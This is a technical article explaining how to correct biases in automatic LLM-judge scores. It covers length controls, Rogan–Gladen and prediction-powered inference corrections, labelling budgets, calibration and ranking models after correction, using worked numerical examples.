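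Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted mediator. They aim to estimate a controlled direct effect, which is the difference that replacing the baseline with the model would make if length stayed fixed. Li and colleagues call length a confounder, though they add that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. The regression is the same either way, but "mediator" is more accurate because the length of an answer doesn't determine which model wrote it.

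The main risk is that content confounds the relationship between length and preference. A correct extra step makes an answer longer and better. The regression has a term for length but none for content, so the length coefficient includes the extra step's effect on preference.

In the worked case, the length term of 0.38 might come entirely from a grader that likes padding, or entirely from a grader that is indifferent to length and recognises useful content. The fitted coefficients would be the same, but the true answers to several questions would not be:

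| | Extra text is padding | Extra text is useful content |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded win rate | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Win rate after the length correction | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| True win rate if someone deleted the extra text | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| True win rate if the model said the same things in fewer words | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| True win rate with a grader indifferent to length | 40.1% | 49.5% |

"The same length" is therefore ambiguous. The correction gives the right result for deletion in both cases. An evaluator who wants to measure content quality needs one of the last two rows, but can't tell from the records which column applies.

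The true win rate without length bias can also lie outside the range from 40.1% to 49.5%. A model might ramble when it doesn't know the answer, making its longest answers its worst. Their low quality would offset part of the grader's preference for length, so the estimated length coefficient would be too small and the true win rate would be below 40.1%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing their analysis as "still observational". They give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes a response both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials to separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the same problem for tone in 2025.

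Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) illustrates how a style control can remove merit. It applies the same kind of regression to users' votes, with length, formatting and loading time as features. A response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth on the company's leaderboard.

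Users also preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with more careful thought, but also that an unobserved confounder may be responsible. Reasoning could be that confounder, if it both delays a response and improves it. If so, controlling for loading time removes part of that improvement from the model's score. A version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before it answers fell from second place to seventh when loading time was the only control. The same report found that the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, though such prompts were too rare to affect the overall ranking much.

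An alternative is to measure the content directly. In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional factuality setting, which checks individual claims in the responses and gives the result a 25% weight in the score. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* contrasts this with style control, which only estimates how much presentation sways voters. However, a factuality score can favor shorter responses. A response with 18 true claims out of 20 is 90% accurate and one with five out of five is 100% accurate, but many users would find the first more helpful. Arena makes the same point and leaves the setting off by default.

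### Length as a sign of information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against correcting for length. It divides the quality that a grader perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability includes correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the instruction did not already determine. In this account, length affects the win rate mainly because longer answers tend to hold more information.

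GPT-4 evidently doesn't always favor longer answers when it grades. In one test, repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

That does not show that the grader is free of length bias, because few models pad their answers by repeating them word for word. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 chose a needlessly long answer to a simple question about whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred the short one. Conditional entropy also includes information the user doesn't need, so a high information mass does not justify the extra credit.

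Their more serious challenge comes from a comparison with human judgements. They gave GPT-4 three prompts, one asking for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one, called "quality enhancement", for answers that are detailed, relevant and logical. People then compared these answers with AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and with new references of similar length.

| Prompt | Raw automatic win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate, usual references | Human win rate, references of similar length |
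|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Quality enhancement | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Against the usual references, the length-controlled figures differ from the human ones by 24, 7 and 17 points, and the raw figures are much closer. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. But the human judges were comparing answers of different lengths, so their figures include their own preference for length or detail. Figures corrected for length should therefore differ from the human ones.

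The last column is the fairer test because it comes much closer to holding length equal. The length-controlled figures differ from it by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The third error is still substantial, because the correction treats the whole gain from the quality-enhancement prompt as an effect of length. It puts those answers level with the baseline, but people preferred them 59% of the time even against references of similar length. At least some of the extra text was useful content, so the correction lowered their score too much.

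The new references come from AdapAlpaca, a modified benchmark. GPT-4 wrote a set of reference answers in each of five length bands, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and the grader compares each answer with a reference from the same band. With these references, the automatic win rates were within about 1.1 points of the human ones for all three prompts. This method requires new reference answers and new grading, so it is not a re-analysis of the recorded results. GPT-4 also wrote the tested answers and did the grading, so the close match may not hold for other models.

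Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to examine direct preference optimisation, a training method that tends to make answers longer. The method lengthened the average answer of TÜLU 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, from 184 words to 267 and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval by 8.3 points. With references of similar length, the gain was 7.0 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on a length advantage.

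The case for controlling length rests more on how developers behave than on what length means. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's designers stopped tolerating the length bias when they found that the leaderboard could be manipulated in ways that human judgement probably could not. Padding is easy to add, and if a benchmark rewards it, developers will produce models that pad their answers more. A correction that sometimes takes away deserved credit may therefore still be worth having on a public leaderboard. The argument is much weaker for a private choice between two models whose developers never saw the test.

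### Subtracting the average score at each length

Both regressions above need to know which models took part in each comparison. Huang and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the score and length of each answer. They designed it for reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and give each answer a numerical score, and which developers use both for training and for grading. The method assumes that:

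recorded score = true score + length effect

To estimate the length effect for an answer, the analyst takes the average score of all the answers of roughly the same length. Suppose a long answer scores higher than a short one:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded score | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Average score of answers of similar length | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Score after subtraction | 0.5 | 0.1 |

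The long answer scored 0.8 higher, but long answers usually score 1.2 higher, so after the correction the short answer is 0.4 ahead. A refined version replaces the plain average with locally weighted regression, which fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving more weight to those closest in length and less to outliers. The shape of the length effect then comes from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a curve such as tanh in advance.

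Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. The charted gains in accuracy were:

| Method | Average gain in points | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty per character | 2.18 | 5.97 | −1.76 |
| Local average | 2.93 | 9.01 | −1.03 |
| Locally weighted regression | 3.11 | 9.22 | −1.02 |

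In the paper's text, the 3.11-point gain comes from a variant that applies a fixed penalty first, but in the chart that variant gains only 2.29. The average correlation between score and length also fell from 0.29 to 0.02, but this is weaker evidence than the gains, because subtracting the average score at each length is bound to reduce that correlation. The same method applied to headers, lists and bold text gained 1.86 points on average.

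A fixed penalty does almost as well on average, but its effect depends on the scale of the scores. A penalty of 0.001 points per character left one reward model, Eurus-RM-7b, as easy to manipulate through answer length as before, with a relative variation of 37.8% across the concise, ordinary and verbose prompts. Locally weighted regression cut this to 11.8%. A penalty such as OpenAI's 2.99 points per 500 characters on HealthBench therefore can't simply be reused with another grader or benchmark.

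The method's main assumption is that true quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers really are better on average, the subtraction removes that advantage along with the bias. The method also ignores which model wrote each answer. If the best models in the records also write the longest answers, their quality raises the average score at that length, and subtracting that average removes part of their lead. AlpacaEval's regression avoids this because it compares each model's longer answers with its own shorter ones. The choice of method made little difference on AlpacaEval's records, where the two methods' rankings had correlations of 0.974 and 0.975 with the February 2024 Arena ranking.

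When quality may depend on length, Huang and colleagues multiply the estimated length effect by a constant before subtracting it. A constant of 1 treats the whole effect as bias, and 0 treats it all as merit. An analyst can do the same with the AlpacaEval regression. In the worked case, removing none, half or all of the length term gives win rates of 49.5%, 44.8% and 40.1%. If all three win rates lead to the same decision, the analyst has little need to settle how much of the length effect is bias. If they don't, the analyst has to choose the constant using evidence from outside the recorded grades, such as an experiment that shortens a sample of answers without changing their content.

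## Correcting scores with a human-labelled sample

The corrections for severity, self-preference and length each remove one bias, which the analyst has to name and model. An analyst who can pay for some human grading doesn't need to model each bias separately. People grade a sample of the stored outputs, and the gap between their grades and the automatic ones measures the automatic grader's total error, whatever its cause. That includes mistakes that an analyst couldn't find from the recorded grades alone, such as a wrong dose that the automatic grader missed.

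*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a simulated example. A developer adds style rules to a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews. An automatic grader scores the feedback for 60 sessions, with and without the rules, and finds a difference of −0.08 points out of 25. But the rules make the feedback shorter and the grader favours longer feedback, which hides a true gain of 1.5 points. The developer can correct for this without knowing about the length bias. After a person grades 15 randomly chosen outputs of each version, the corrected gain is 1.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

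The corrected scores reflect the human graders' standard, so they keep any bias that those graders share with the automatic grader. They also depend on the rule the analyst uses to combine verdicts when the human graders disagree.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to pass-or-fail grades.

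Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 passes 540 of them. Its specificity is 0.7, so it fails 280 of the 400 incorrect answers and wrongly passes the other 120. The recorded pass rate is (540 + 120) / 1,000 = 66%. In general:

recorded rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

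In the example, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%. The analyst estimates the sensitivity and specificity from the labelled sample. The formula also works for win rates if "correct" means that people preferred model A's answer.

The size and direction of the bias depend on how good the evaluated model is:

| True pass rate | 0% | 25% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
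|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pass rate | 30% | 45% | 60% | 66% | 75% | 90% |

This grader scores weak models too high and very strong ones too low, so subtracting the same number of points from every model would be wrong. It also shrinks differences, since a 10-point improvement in the true rate raises the recorded rate by only 6 points. A recorded rate below 30% or above 90% gives an impossible corrected rate, such as −5% for a recorded 27%. Lee and colleagues set such results to 0% or 100%. A result far outside that range suggests that the sensitivity or specificity is wrong for these outputs.

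### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, each with its own sampling error. Suppose there are 1,200 stored outputs, and people grade a random 200 of them. They find 120 correct answers, of which the grader passed 108, and 80 incorrect ones, of which it failed 56. On the other 1,000 outputs the recorded pass rate is 66%. Lee and colleagues give the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

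variance = (A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

| Part | Source of the error | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recorded pass rate | 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000 | 0.00022 |
| B | Specificity | 0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 80 | 0.00042 |
| C | Sensitivity | 0.6² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 120 | 0.00027 |

The sum is 0.00091, and dividing it by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.0025. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. Three quarters of the variance comes from the labelled sample, so more automatic grades would narrow the interval only slightly. For small samples, Lee and colleagues improve the interval by adding imaginary results to the counts. They add one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity, and the same to those used for specificity. They also add about two passes and two fails to the recorded results.

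They simulated this grader at 21 true rates, with 1,000 automatic grades and 200 labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21. Intervals calculated from the raw grades almost never contained it, except at a few true rates. At a true rate of 60%, for example, a typical raw interval runs from 63% to 69%.

On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the team estimated win rates for six older models, such as GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4.1-mini was the grader, and a random 10% of the votes served as the labelled sample. The 95% intervals contained the win rate from the human votes in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. They were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, a margin of 9 to 13 points on either side.

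On their own, the 200 human grades in the example give a pass rate of 60% with a margin of error of 6.8 points. Combining them with 1,000 automatic grades through the Rogan–Gladen correction widens the margin to 10 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human grades alone. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to help, even with unlimited automatic grades. At 0.9, it helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval when estimating GPT-4's win rate, so the task matters as well as the grader. Single votes on Chatbot Arena are probably hard for anyone to predict, which would limit the sensitivity and specificity of even a good grader.

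The correction breaks down as the grader approaches chance. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. If J is 0, the recorded rate is the same whatever the true rate is, and the formula divides by zero. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, J is 0.2, so a one-point error in the recorded rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. With the sample sizes above, the margin would be 37 points on either side.

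Some graders are this weak. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade the answers of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the grader may have been no better than chance. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval before relying on any corrected score. The Rogan–Gladen correction is unusable if the interval includes 0.

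### The difference estimator

Prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. Its simplest form, the difference estimator, starts from the fact that in any set of outputs:

average automatic grade = average human grade + average error

If people grade a random sample, the average error in that sample equals the average error in the rest, apart from chance. The analyst can therefore measure it in the sample and subtract it from the rest:

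corrected average = automatic average on the rest − (automatic average on the sample − human average on the sample)

Suppose the grader passes 66% of the outputs that have no human grades. In the labelled sample, it passes 65%, while people pass 58%. Its average error is 7 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 66 − 7 = 59%. The grader may have wrongly passed some outputs and wrongly failed others, but only the net error affects the corrected rate. The same subtraction works for average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

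Rearranging the formula shows more clearly what the automatic grades contribute:

corrected average = human average on the sample + weight × (automatic average on the rest − automatic average on the sample)

The difference estimator uses a weight of 1, which gives 58% + 1 × (66% − 65%) = 59%. The grader passed slightly fewer outputs in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly worse answers, so the correction raises the human average to compensate.

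A weight of 1 isn't usually the best choice, because the grader's own errors cause part of the one-point gap. A refined version called PPI++ chooses the weight that minimises the variance:

weight = (covariance of automatic and human grades / variance of automatic grades) × (unlabelled outputs / all outputs)

The Rogan–Gladen correction fits the same pattern with a weight of 1 / J. This is because applying its formula to the labelled sample itself returns exactly the human pass rate, so only the gap between the two recorded rates, divided by J, can move the result away from it. Suppose that 116 of the 200 labelled outputs are correct, and that the grader passes 104 of those and 26 of the 84 incorrect ones. All four methods then use the same records:

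| Method | Weight | Corrected rate | Usual margin with this type of grader | Margin if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 0 | 58.0% | 6.8 points | 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | 58.5% | 5.6 points | 6.7 points |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 59.0% | 6.5 points | 9.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.70 | 59.7% | 9.9 points | 37.3 points |

(The margins are for 95% intervals, a true rate of 60%, 200 labels and 1,000 other outputs. The "usual" grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.)

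As the grader gets worse, PPI++ gives it less weight and ends up using the human grades alone, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction gives it more weight, so its margin of error grows sharply. The plain difference estimator can also do worse than human grades alone, because it always gives the grader a weight of 1, however bad the grader is.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering is general. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who studied tone on Chatbot Arena.) With random labelling and large samples, the difference estimator has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect grader that is better than chance. For pass-or-fail grades, PPI++ has the lowest variance that any method can achieve without further assumptions.

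They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and 10% of the votes as labels. The average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for the difference estimator and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, whose intervals were so wide that they excluded almost nothing. The usual formula applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone gives intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the automatic grades seem to have added nothing useful. The graders' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, which is too low for any correction to extract much information from their grades.

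### Labels from a different set of outputs

A random sample from the records being corrected satisfies the assumptions of both methods, so the more precise one, PPI++, is the better choice. This reasoning does not apply if the analyst reuses labels from an earlier evaluation to save money.

Suppose the true pass rate was 75% in the old labelled sample and is 50% in the current records. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both, so it passed 75% of the old outputs and passes 60% of the current ones. In the old sample, its false passes and false fails cancelled out, so its average error was zero. The difference estimator therefore subtracts nothing and gives 60%, which is 10 points too high. Rogan–Gladen gives the true rate, (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%.

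The weights explain the reversal. In a random sample, a gap between the two recorded rates is mostly chance, so a small weight is best. Here the gap is real, but the recorded rate fell by only 15 points while the true rate fell by 25. Dividing the 15 points by J gives the full 25. PPI++ is even less accurate than the difference estimator here. With 200 old labels and 1,000 current outputs, its weight is 0.5, so its estimate is 75% − 0.5 × 15% = 67.5%.

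Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that held the current true rate at 50% and varied the old one from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. They give this as the main reason to use it despite its larger variance.

But Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, and these may depend on features of the outputs. Suppose the grader is more lenient towards long answers, and the true pass rate is 60% for short and long answers alike:

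| | Short answers | Long answers | Old sample (half long) | Current records (80% long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Recorded pass rate | 55% | 77% | 66% | 72.6% |

The recorded rate rises by 6.6 points only because the answers have become longer. Rogan–Gladen with the old sensitivity and specificity gives (0.726 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 71%, an error of 11 points. The difference estimator subtracts the old average error of 6 points to give 66.6%. Both are wrong, but Rogan–Gladen is further off because it divides the 6.6-point rise by J = 0.6, even though the rise reflects a change in the grader's behaviour rather than in quality.

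Lee and colleagues suggest a solution for future work, which is to correct short and long answers separately and then combine the results. Here that gives (0.55 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.75 = 60% for short answers and (0.77 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.45 = 60% for long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly handles graders with uneven accuracy by putting their error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, which can use separate rates for different groups of outputs. With either method, the analyst again has to identify the feature that causes the problem, and each group needs enough labels of its own.

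The relevant feature may be which model wrote the outputs. When Fiedler used Gemma 4 31B to grade biology answers, J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. On mathematics the values were 0.64 and 0.67, a difference that could be chance. An analyst who used labels on Qwen's answers to correct Gemma 3 12B's biology score would divide by nearly three times the right number.

The analyst can check an old sample by having people grade some current outputs, but a useful check takes many labels. Estimating a specificity of 0.7 to within 10 points takes about 80 incorrect outputs. If 60% of the outputs are correct, people have to grade 200 to find that many. Those 200 labels would be enough to correct the current records with PPI++ without using the old sample. Reusing an old sample therefore makes most sense when the same kind of evaluation will recur many times and one careful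 check can cover all of them.

### How many outputs to label

Automatic grades make each human label worth more, by an amount that depends on how closely the two kinds of grade correlate. Arawjo gives the formula for PPI++:

effective labels = labels / (1 − squared correlation × (1 − labels / all outputs))

The result is the number of human labels that would be equally precise without any automatic grades. For 50 labels among 1,000 outputs:

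| Squared correlation between automatic and human grades | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective labels | 50 | 62 | 81 | 116 | 208 |

Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between automatic and human grades. In simulations at that level, adding automatic grades made the human labels about 1.5 times as valuable. Below 0.2, the gain can be close to zero, and Arawjo advises analysing the human grades alone or improving the grader.

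An analyst can also use the formula to plan how many outputs to label. Estimating a pass rate of about 60% to within 5 points takes 369 labels if the analyst uses human labels alone. With grader scores for 10,000 stored outputs and a squared correlation of 0.4 between grader scores and human labels, about 225 human labels are enough.

Correlation is a stricter test than the percentage of matching grades. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 agrees with people on 82% of answers when 60% are correct, but the squared correlation is only 0.39. If 95% of answers are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time but contributes no information. Good agreement also doesn't make raw automatic scores safe to use in significance tests, where Arawjo found they can produce many false positives.

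Arawjo advises at least 30 labels for each model or condition, and the accompanying software, evalstats, does not report corrected statistics for fewer than 15. Thirty labels are too few to tell whether the grader meets the correlation thresholds. If the squared correlation in a sample of 30 is 0.4, the 95% interval is roughly 0.12 to 0.65, so the grader might be useless or very good. The estimated weight in PPI++ is also unstable in small samples.

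Perfect agreement between the grader and the human labels in a small sample is also a problem, because the correction then treats the grader as free of error. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs, one that the grader scores too high by the smallest possible step and one that it scores too low by the same amount. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the interval widens to reflect uncertainty about it.

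If people label only the outputs that look suspicious, the sample will exaggerate the grader's errors, so a random draw is the simplest safe rule. The analyst can sample one kind of output more heavily, provided that every output has a known chance of selection. Chen and colleagues describe an extension that divides each error by that chance. If people label every borderline answer and a random tenth of the others, each error found among the others counts ten times.

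The labelled outputs must also not be used to develop the grader. If a developer adjusts the grader's prompt until the grader agrees with the human labels, it will do better on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends using a separate set of labels for such adjustments.

### The limit on savings

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how many human labels automatic grading can save. If the evaluated model is at least as good as the grader, no correction that gives unbiased estimates from pass-or-fail grades can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many automatic grades there are.

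A true-or-false test illustrates why. The evaluated model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The grader also answers 90 correctly, and passes an answer if it matches its own. The grades are most informative if the grader's ten mistakes all fall on questions that the model got right. The grader then fails all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, so only half of the answers it fails are wrong. The squared correlation between the grades and the true results is 0.44, so each human label used with the grades is worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.44) = 1.8 labels used alone. As both accuracies approach 100%, this maximum approaches 2.

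The savings were usually smaller in practice. On the knowledge test MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models graded much weaker ones. The limit matters most to developers testing a new model that may be better than any available grader. It may not apply when grading is easier than answering. For example, a grader with an answer key may grade 98% of answers correctly on a test where the model being tested scores 90%.

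### Graded scales

The difference estimator works unchanged for the average of a graded scale. If the automatic grader averages 6.8 on the unlabelled items and 6.7 on the labelled sample, and people average 6.1 on that sample, the corrected average is 6.8 − (6.7 − 6.1) = 6.2.

The correction can be large. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared language models with human graders on three collections of essays. On one collection, scored from 1 to 6, GPT-OSS 120B scored essays 1.47 points too low on average when its prompt gave only the scale, and 0.68 too low when the prompt included the full scoring guidelines. For Llama 3.1 70B, the guidelines reduced the average error from 0.39 points to 0.05 on that collection but increased it from 0.66 to 0.83 on another. An average error measured with one prompt or one set of essays therefore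 can't be reused for another.

Kucia and colleagues also calculated the smallest labelled sample needed to detect a bias, meaning that the 95% interval for the average error excludes zero. Very small samples were often enough for traits such as grammar, but traits such as content and organisation typically needed much larger ones. They conclude that small labelled samples can support a correction. But detecting a bias takes fewer labelled essays than measuring it precisely. If the grader is a full point too harsh and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, a handful of essays is enough to detect the bias, but estimating it to within 0.1 points takes about 250.

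An evaluator may also want to know how many outputs deserve each grade. Lee and colleagues extend Rogan–Gladen to this case by estimating how often each true grade receives each automatic grade. They simulated 1,000 conference papers on a six-grade scale, with a grader that avoids the extremes and a labelled sample of 200:

| | Strong reject | Reject | Weak reject | Weak accept | Accept | Strong accept |
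|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 150 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Automatic grades | 40 | 127 | 322 | 312 | 157 | 43 |
| Corrected | 54 | 150 | 280 | 265 | 195 | 57 |

The correction helps most with weak accepts and accepts. For weak rejects, it replaces an overestimate of 22 with an underestimate of 20. A six-grade scale has 30 separate error rates to estimate, compared with two for pass-or-fail grades, so each estimate is based on few labels. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades or assuming that the grader confuses only neighbouring grades.

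### Correcting individual scores

Some uses need a corrected score for every output, for instance to find the ones below a quality threshold. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compares two methods that learn a conversion from automatic to human scores. Hierarchical Bayesian calibration fits a straight line:

human score = offset + slope × automatic score + noise

The offset corrects severity and the slope corrects the spread of the grades. In one of Morandi's fits the offset was 1.10 and the slope 0.86, so an automatic score of 3 became 1.10 + 0.86 × 3 = 3.68. When there are several scoring criteria, a hierarchical fit pulls each criterion's line towards the average line, so a new criterion with only five labels can use information from the others. A slope near zero indicates that the automatic scores hardly follow the human ones, and Morandi recommends raising an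 alarm if the probability that the slope is below 0.3 exceeds 5%.

Learned score transport replaces the line with a curve. A small neural network moves each score in small steps to its corrected value, setting the direction and speed as it goes. Training adjusts the network until the corrected scores are close to the reference scores. The curve can take almost any smooth shape, but fitting it takes more labels than fitting a line.

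Morandi tested both methods on 200 answers with scores from 1 to 5:

| Method | Labels | Error in the average | Typical error per answer | Mismatch in the distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Score transport | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Score transport | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

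(The mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.)

Both methods nearly eliminate the error in the average with 100 labels. Adding the other 1,400 doesn't improve the line, because it has only two parameters to fit, but score transport keeps improving. Morandi recommends the line for 50 to 100 labels per criterion and score transport for about 1,000 or more.

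That advice rests on weak evidence. The reference scores came from GPT-4 instead of people. The biased grader was a formula that Morandi wrote, and it included a curve that no straight line could fit, so score transport was bound to do better eventually. The comparison used a single criterion, so it didn't test the hierarchical part of the Bayesian method. Morandi also ran score transport with only one random split of the data. Over 50 splits, the line's typical error had a standard deviation of 0.023, which is larger than the 0.016 difference between the methods at 100 labels.

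A simpler curve might work as well, though Morandi didn't test one. For a scale with few grades, Chen and colleagues replace each automatic grade with the average human grade of the labelled outputs that received that automatic grade. They then apply the difference estimator to the converted grades. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relationship between automatic and human grades was curved, and a smooth curve did about equally well.

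### Errors within groups

A correction can be right on average and still wrong for particular kinds of output. Suppose a grader compares pairs of answers and reports 80% confidence in each choice. People agree with it 65% of the time when it picks the longer answer and 95% of the time when it picks the shorter one. If both cases are equally common, the average agreement is 80% and the grader looks calibrated, but a model that writes long answers would still get too much credit.

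*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects such errors with multicalibration, which requires the grader's confidence to match human preferences within each of many overlapping groups. Classical versions search the labelled data for a group and a confidence range where the two differ, adjust the confidence there, and repeat until the remaining differences are small. In the example, the grader's confidence would become 65% for longer answers and 95% for shorter ones.

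The analyst doesn't have to name every group, because CallM looks for patterns of error in a language model's numerical summary of the text. The paper proves a limit on the bias that remains in unnamed groups, but the limit is useful only if the summary contains enough information about the group or the grader's errors. For a bias the analyst names, such as a preference for longer answers, the limit doesn't include error from information missing in the summary. On five sets of human preferences, CallM reduced bias in both named and unnamed groups and predicted people's choices more accurately than the original grader.

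CallM works on pairwise preferences and needs the grader's confidence, which many logs don't contain. On a graded scale, an analyst can run a simple version of the same check by comparing the average automatic grade with the average human grade within each group and score range. Each comparison uses only part of the labelled sample, so with 200 labels an analyst can realistically check a few groups chosen in advance, but not dozens.

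## Comparing and ranking models after correction

Evaluators compare models to learn which is better and whether the gap is real. The simplest form of the Rogan–Gladen correction can't help with the first question because it never changes the models' order.

### Shared error rates preserve the order

Suppose an analyst estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity once and uses the same two values for every model. For any two models A and B, the correction then gives:

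B's corrected rate − A's corrected rate = (B's recorded rate − A's recorded rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The difference between two models' corrected rates is the difference between their recorded rates divided by Youden's J, because the rest of the formula is the same for both models and cancels. J is positive for any grader that is better than chance, so dividing by it doesn't change the sign of the difference. The model with the higher recorded rate therefore also has the higher corrected rate, except that two impossible results, such as −3% and −8%, become a tie when the analyst sets both to zero.

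Suppose a grader passes 66% of A's answers and 69% of B's. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected rates are (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 60% and (0.69 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 65%. The gap grows from 3 points to 5, but its margin of error grows too. With 1,000 answers per model and 200 human labels, the recorded gap is 3 ± 4.1 points and the corrected gap is 5 ± 6.9, so neither gap is good evidence that B is better.

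Other corrections that treat all models alike also leave the ranking unchanged. Subtracting the same average error from every score preserves the gaps between models, and converting automatic scores to human scores with an upward-sloping line scales every gap by the same factor.

A curved correction can change the ranking of models if the analyst applies it to individual grades before averaging. Suppose outputs with automatic grades of 1, 3 and 5 have average human grades of 1, 2 and 5. A model that always gets a 3 drops from an average of 3.0 to 2.0. A model with 55% ones and 45% fives stays at 2.8 and now ranks higher. This can't happen with pass-or-fail grades, because any conversion of two values is a straight line.

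### Error rates that differ by model

Now suppose B's wrong answers are more persuasive than A's, so the grader catches only 60% of them instead of 70%. B's corrected rate becomes (0.69 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.29 / 0.5 = 58%, which puts A ahead by 2 points. B's lead disappears once the grader's specificity on B's answers falls to 62.5%, which is 7.5 points below its specificity on A's.

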